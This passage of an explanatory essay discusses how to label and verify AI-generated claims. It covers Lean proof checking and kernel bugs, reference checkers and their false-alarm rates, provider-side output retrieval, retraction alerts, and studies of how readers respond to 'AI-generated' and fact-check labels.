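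Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that something similar happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. They say the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If so, the theorem is still proved, as long as its formal statement is right, but the Lean check doesn't validate the argument people read. They also show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translator that is always right, but not one that is nearly always right.

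### Running the check

The claim that anyone can recheck it also needs some qualification, because rechecking can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project post's author to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author ran out of memory trying to compile them. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

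Checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the bug report. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. It needed a separate bug in each kernel to pass both, so running a second kernel is still worthwhile if both are up to date.

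Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but two no longer compiled under the newest Lean release, and 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The kernels could not detect either problem. A re-checkable label should therefore record the exact formal statement and the version of Lean that checked it, and the surrounding prose needs a separate check.

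### Checking references

A reference allows an easier but weaker check. Authors can run the same kind of database search as the audits of published papers, using services that also compare the first author, year and journal. Tay ran one such service on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academic papers. It matched 93 with high confidence, including 14 with small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works, mostly with missing identifiers or slightly different titles.

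So every flag in this small test was a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues give the general formula. If a share *e* of items is wrong, and a checker misses a fraction *m* of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction *f* of the right ones, then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong items (*m*) and rejects 10% of correct ones (*f*). If 30% of all items are wrong, 79% of the items it rejects are actually wrong, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. As writers make fewer errors, a checker that doesn't improve will raise mostly false alarms, and people will probably start ignoring it.

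Tay warns that an existence check also stops working if the index includes invented papers, and Google Scholar already lists some. A checker that accepted such a listing would mark an invented reference as "verified".

Even a perfect existence check doesn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, so software also has to compare the sentence with the paper's text. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which sorts citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. Such tools make errors much more often than existence checks do. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of whether a source supported a statement matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Newer models should do better, although one of the human scorers in Singha Roy and colleagues' study of research agents rejected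 many of the overstatements that a model had flagged.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and the checker misjudges 12% of the supported citations and 12% of the unsupported ones. It finds 44 of the 50 but also flags 114 good citations, so only 28% of its flags are correct. An author with an afternoon to go through the 158 flags would find them useful, but the check would be a poor basis for labeling the other 842 citations "checked", partly because six of them are unsupported.

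### Looking the text up in a provider's records

Readers can also sometimes recover provenance by searching for earlier copies of the text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes letting readers highlight a passage and see, within one click, where else it appears word for word. The memo calls this "fuzzy provenance" because a match suggests the text's origin but doesn't prove it. Ordinary web pages can appear in the results without their authors' cooperation.

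Optionally, AI companies would also let search engines index their free models' answers. Each conversation would get its own web address and date, so a search for "drug A may reduce B" could lead back to the chatbot's original answer. This would recover more than a watermark can, including any hedge that later editors removed.

The privacy objection is serious because the answers alone may reveal what someone asked, even if companies publish only the model's side of the conversation and remove personal details. A reader could easily infer the questions from a set of replies about managing one rare illness in one small town. The memo suggests removing precise locations and shuffling the order of the answers. It also considers requiring users to opt in, but says this could greatly reduce reliability because few records would be left to match.

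A provider could instead keep the records private and answer only whether a submitted text resembles one of its outputs. Krishna and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They searched 15 million stored outputs by meaning instead of exact wording, and detected 80 to 97% of paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. This exposes much less, but the provider still has to keep everyone's outputs, and a suspicious employer could use the service to check an employee's emails.

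Neither design would help much with the consultant's slide. "Drug A reduces B" no longer exactly matches "drug A may reduce B", and matching by meaning could turn up thousands of unrelated answers. The memo's version also leaves out paid models, which a consultant is quite likely to use.

### Claims with no cheap check

Checking whether drug A reduces B requires a trial, or at least an expert review of existing trials. Other claims rest on evidence a reader can't access, such as confidential company data or an unrecorded interview. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives, and a recommendation depends partly on values, which can't be looked up in a database.

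Keeping the label matters most when a claim is expensive to check. If a trial costs $10 million and 10,000 people later use the result, a reliable label lets them all rely on that one trial. Without the label, each of them must trust the claim blindly, search for the trial again, or do without the claim.

### Getting corrections to existing copies

A label that was right when someone attached it can become wrong later, after copies have spread to other people's files. The main remedy in science is a register of retractions. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) put its database at more than 37,000 retractions and noted that it powers retraction alerts. Reference managers such as Zotero compare the identifiers in a researcher's library with the database and warn about matches. The researcher can get a warning without looking anything up, even about a PDF saved years before the retraction.

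The alert still depends on several organisations passing it on. In 2024 the US standards body NISO issued a recommended practice for this, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern*. NISO asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" in front of the paper's title, to publish a free notice with its own identifier, and to send the updated record promptly to the databases that list the paper. The practice doesn't cover when a journal should retract a paper, and it provides no way to flag a sentence that someone has copied without its reference.

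Speed also matters, because a claim keeps spreading until the notice appears. For COVID-19 research, Science Chronicle (2025) reports a median of 29 days to retraction for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. Even after a notice appears, readers often miss it, and so do chatbots. An AI Incident Database entry describes a test in which GPT-4o's answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

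Versioned documents make some of this easier. If a citation names version 1 of a claim, software can detect that version 2 exists or that the author has withdrawn the claim. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes protocols for revisions and citations in the repository that holds its manuscripts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had repaired 14 papers there by 10 October, besides the three it withdrew. The withdrawal reached the two dependent papers within a day. This was relatively easy because one company held all three papers and knew how they were connected.

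A paper elsewhere that had relied on the faulty argument would get no such update unless its author, or some software, checked the repository. Software can do this automatically only if each copy keeps an identifier. Even a slide bullet has room for a short link, which would be shorter than the bracketed note it replaces and could lead to a record that someone keeps up to date.

### How readers respond to labels

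A label that survives can mislead readers about claims without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Implied Truth Effect* with 5,271 online participants. A control group saw headlines without any labels, while others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants who saw warnings rated the unlabeled false headlines as more accurate than the control group did.

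A further experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing:

| What participants saw | Willing to share false headlines with a warning | Willing to share false headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus "true" on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

It isn't irrational for readers to trust unmarked headlines more, since the more false headlines a fact-checker marks, the more likely an unmarked one is to be true. This helps readers on average, but it also makes them more likely to believe false headlines that nobody has checked.

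Adding "true" labels solved the problem in this experiment, probably because a missing label then suggested that nobody had checked the headline. A system for claims should likewise have an explicit "not checked" value instead of leaving the field empty. Labeling text as machine-generated may well similarly make unlabeled text look human-written, though these experiments didn't test that.

Readers also penalise people for admitting to AI use. Across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently trusted people and organisations that disclosed using AI less than those that didn't. Disclosure lowered trust by 16% for a professor who used AI in grading, 18% for a company that used it in an advertisement and 20% for a graphic designer. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory didn't remove the effect.

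*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. It arose mainly because people assumed that AI had written the whole headline with no human supervision.

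In the Stanford HAI study of policy messages, an AI label didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages were. That can be consistent with these results because the experiments measured different things. A reader can think less of an author, or doubt a headline a little more, and still find a policy argument just as convincing.

### Why authors drop labels, and what now pushes back

Disclosing AI use therefore brings an author a definite loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust even more, so staying silent is a risk. If disclosure loses an author *D* in trust, exposure loses *X*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, silence loses less trust on average whenever *pX* is smaller than *D*. When exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, an author who cares only about reputation stays silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. For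 a lightly edited paragraph in a routine report, the chance of exposure is surely far lower.

An editor further down the chain has even less reason to keep the label. Removing "written by a model" from the analyst's note makes the briefing look better immediately, and someone else will probably face any later embarrassment.

Sanctions make the consequences worse for authors who are caught passing on unchecked AI output. Tay reports that the preprint server arXiv will now ban authors from submitting for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check a model's output. Examples include invented references, placeholder data and a chatbot's comments left in the text. After the ban, authors can post a further paper only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's computer science section, announced this in a thread on X and explained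 it in an interview with *Nature*, although there was no formal policy page when Tay wrote.

Journals and book publishers have also acted in individual cases. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. It also retracted an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly didn't exist.

The ban gives authors a reason to check references but no additional reason to disclose AI use. An author who checks every reference can avoid the ban without mentioning the chatbot, and disclosing it doesn't protect an author who leaves in one invented paper. The ban also does little about claims that are hard to check, since citing a real paper for something it doesn't show rarely amounts to "incontrovertible evidence". Marking laws address disclosure by requiring AI providers to mark text, which they can do before an author decides whether to disclose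 AI use.

### Origin or checking

This leaves a dispute about whether labels should record machine origin at all. The argument against it is that origin is a poor substitute for what readers want to know. Altay and Gilardi's participants judged true headlines less accurately because the label led them to mark those headlines down. As models come to help with most writing, "AI-assisted" will also become less informative. And if readers trust authors less for disclosing AI use, honest authors are worse off for using the label. A label that recorded only what someone had checked would avoid all three problems and give authors a reason to attach it.

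Defenders of origin labels reply that most claims will never be checked. The Federation of American Scientists argues that knowing a news report came from AI is useful because such reports are currently more prone to fabrication. Origin also takes almost no effort to record when a claim is written, because software can identify it with certainty then, but it is difficult to recover later. If a model has a systematic fault, such as inventing doses, a record of origin is the only practical way to find the other claims it may have affected.

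Knowing a proof's origin also helps in choosing how thoroughly to check it, even where anyone can recompute the verdict. Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to trick the checker. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group and recommends `comparator`, its strictest check, for them.

The two sides partly have different audiences in mind. An auditor, a corpus builder or a proof checker can use the fact that a machine produced a claim without being put off by it, so the record should include that fact. For a reader deciding whether to believe that drug A reduces B, it matters more whether the claim was checked and what the check found. If the claim hasn't been checked, "not checked" is the label that should appear beside it.
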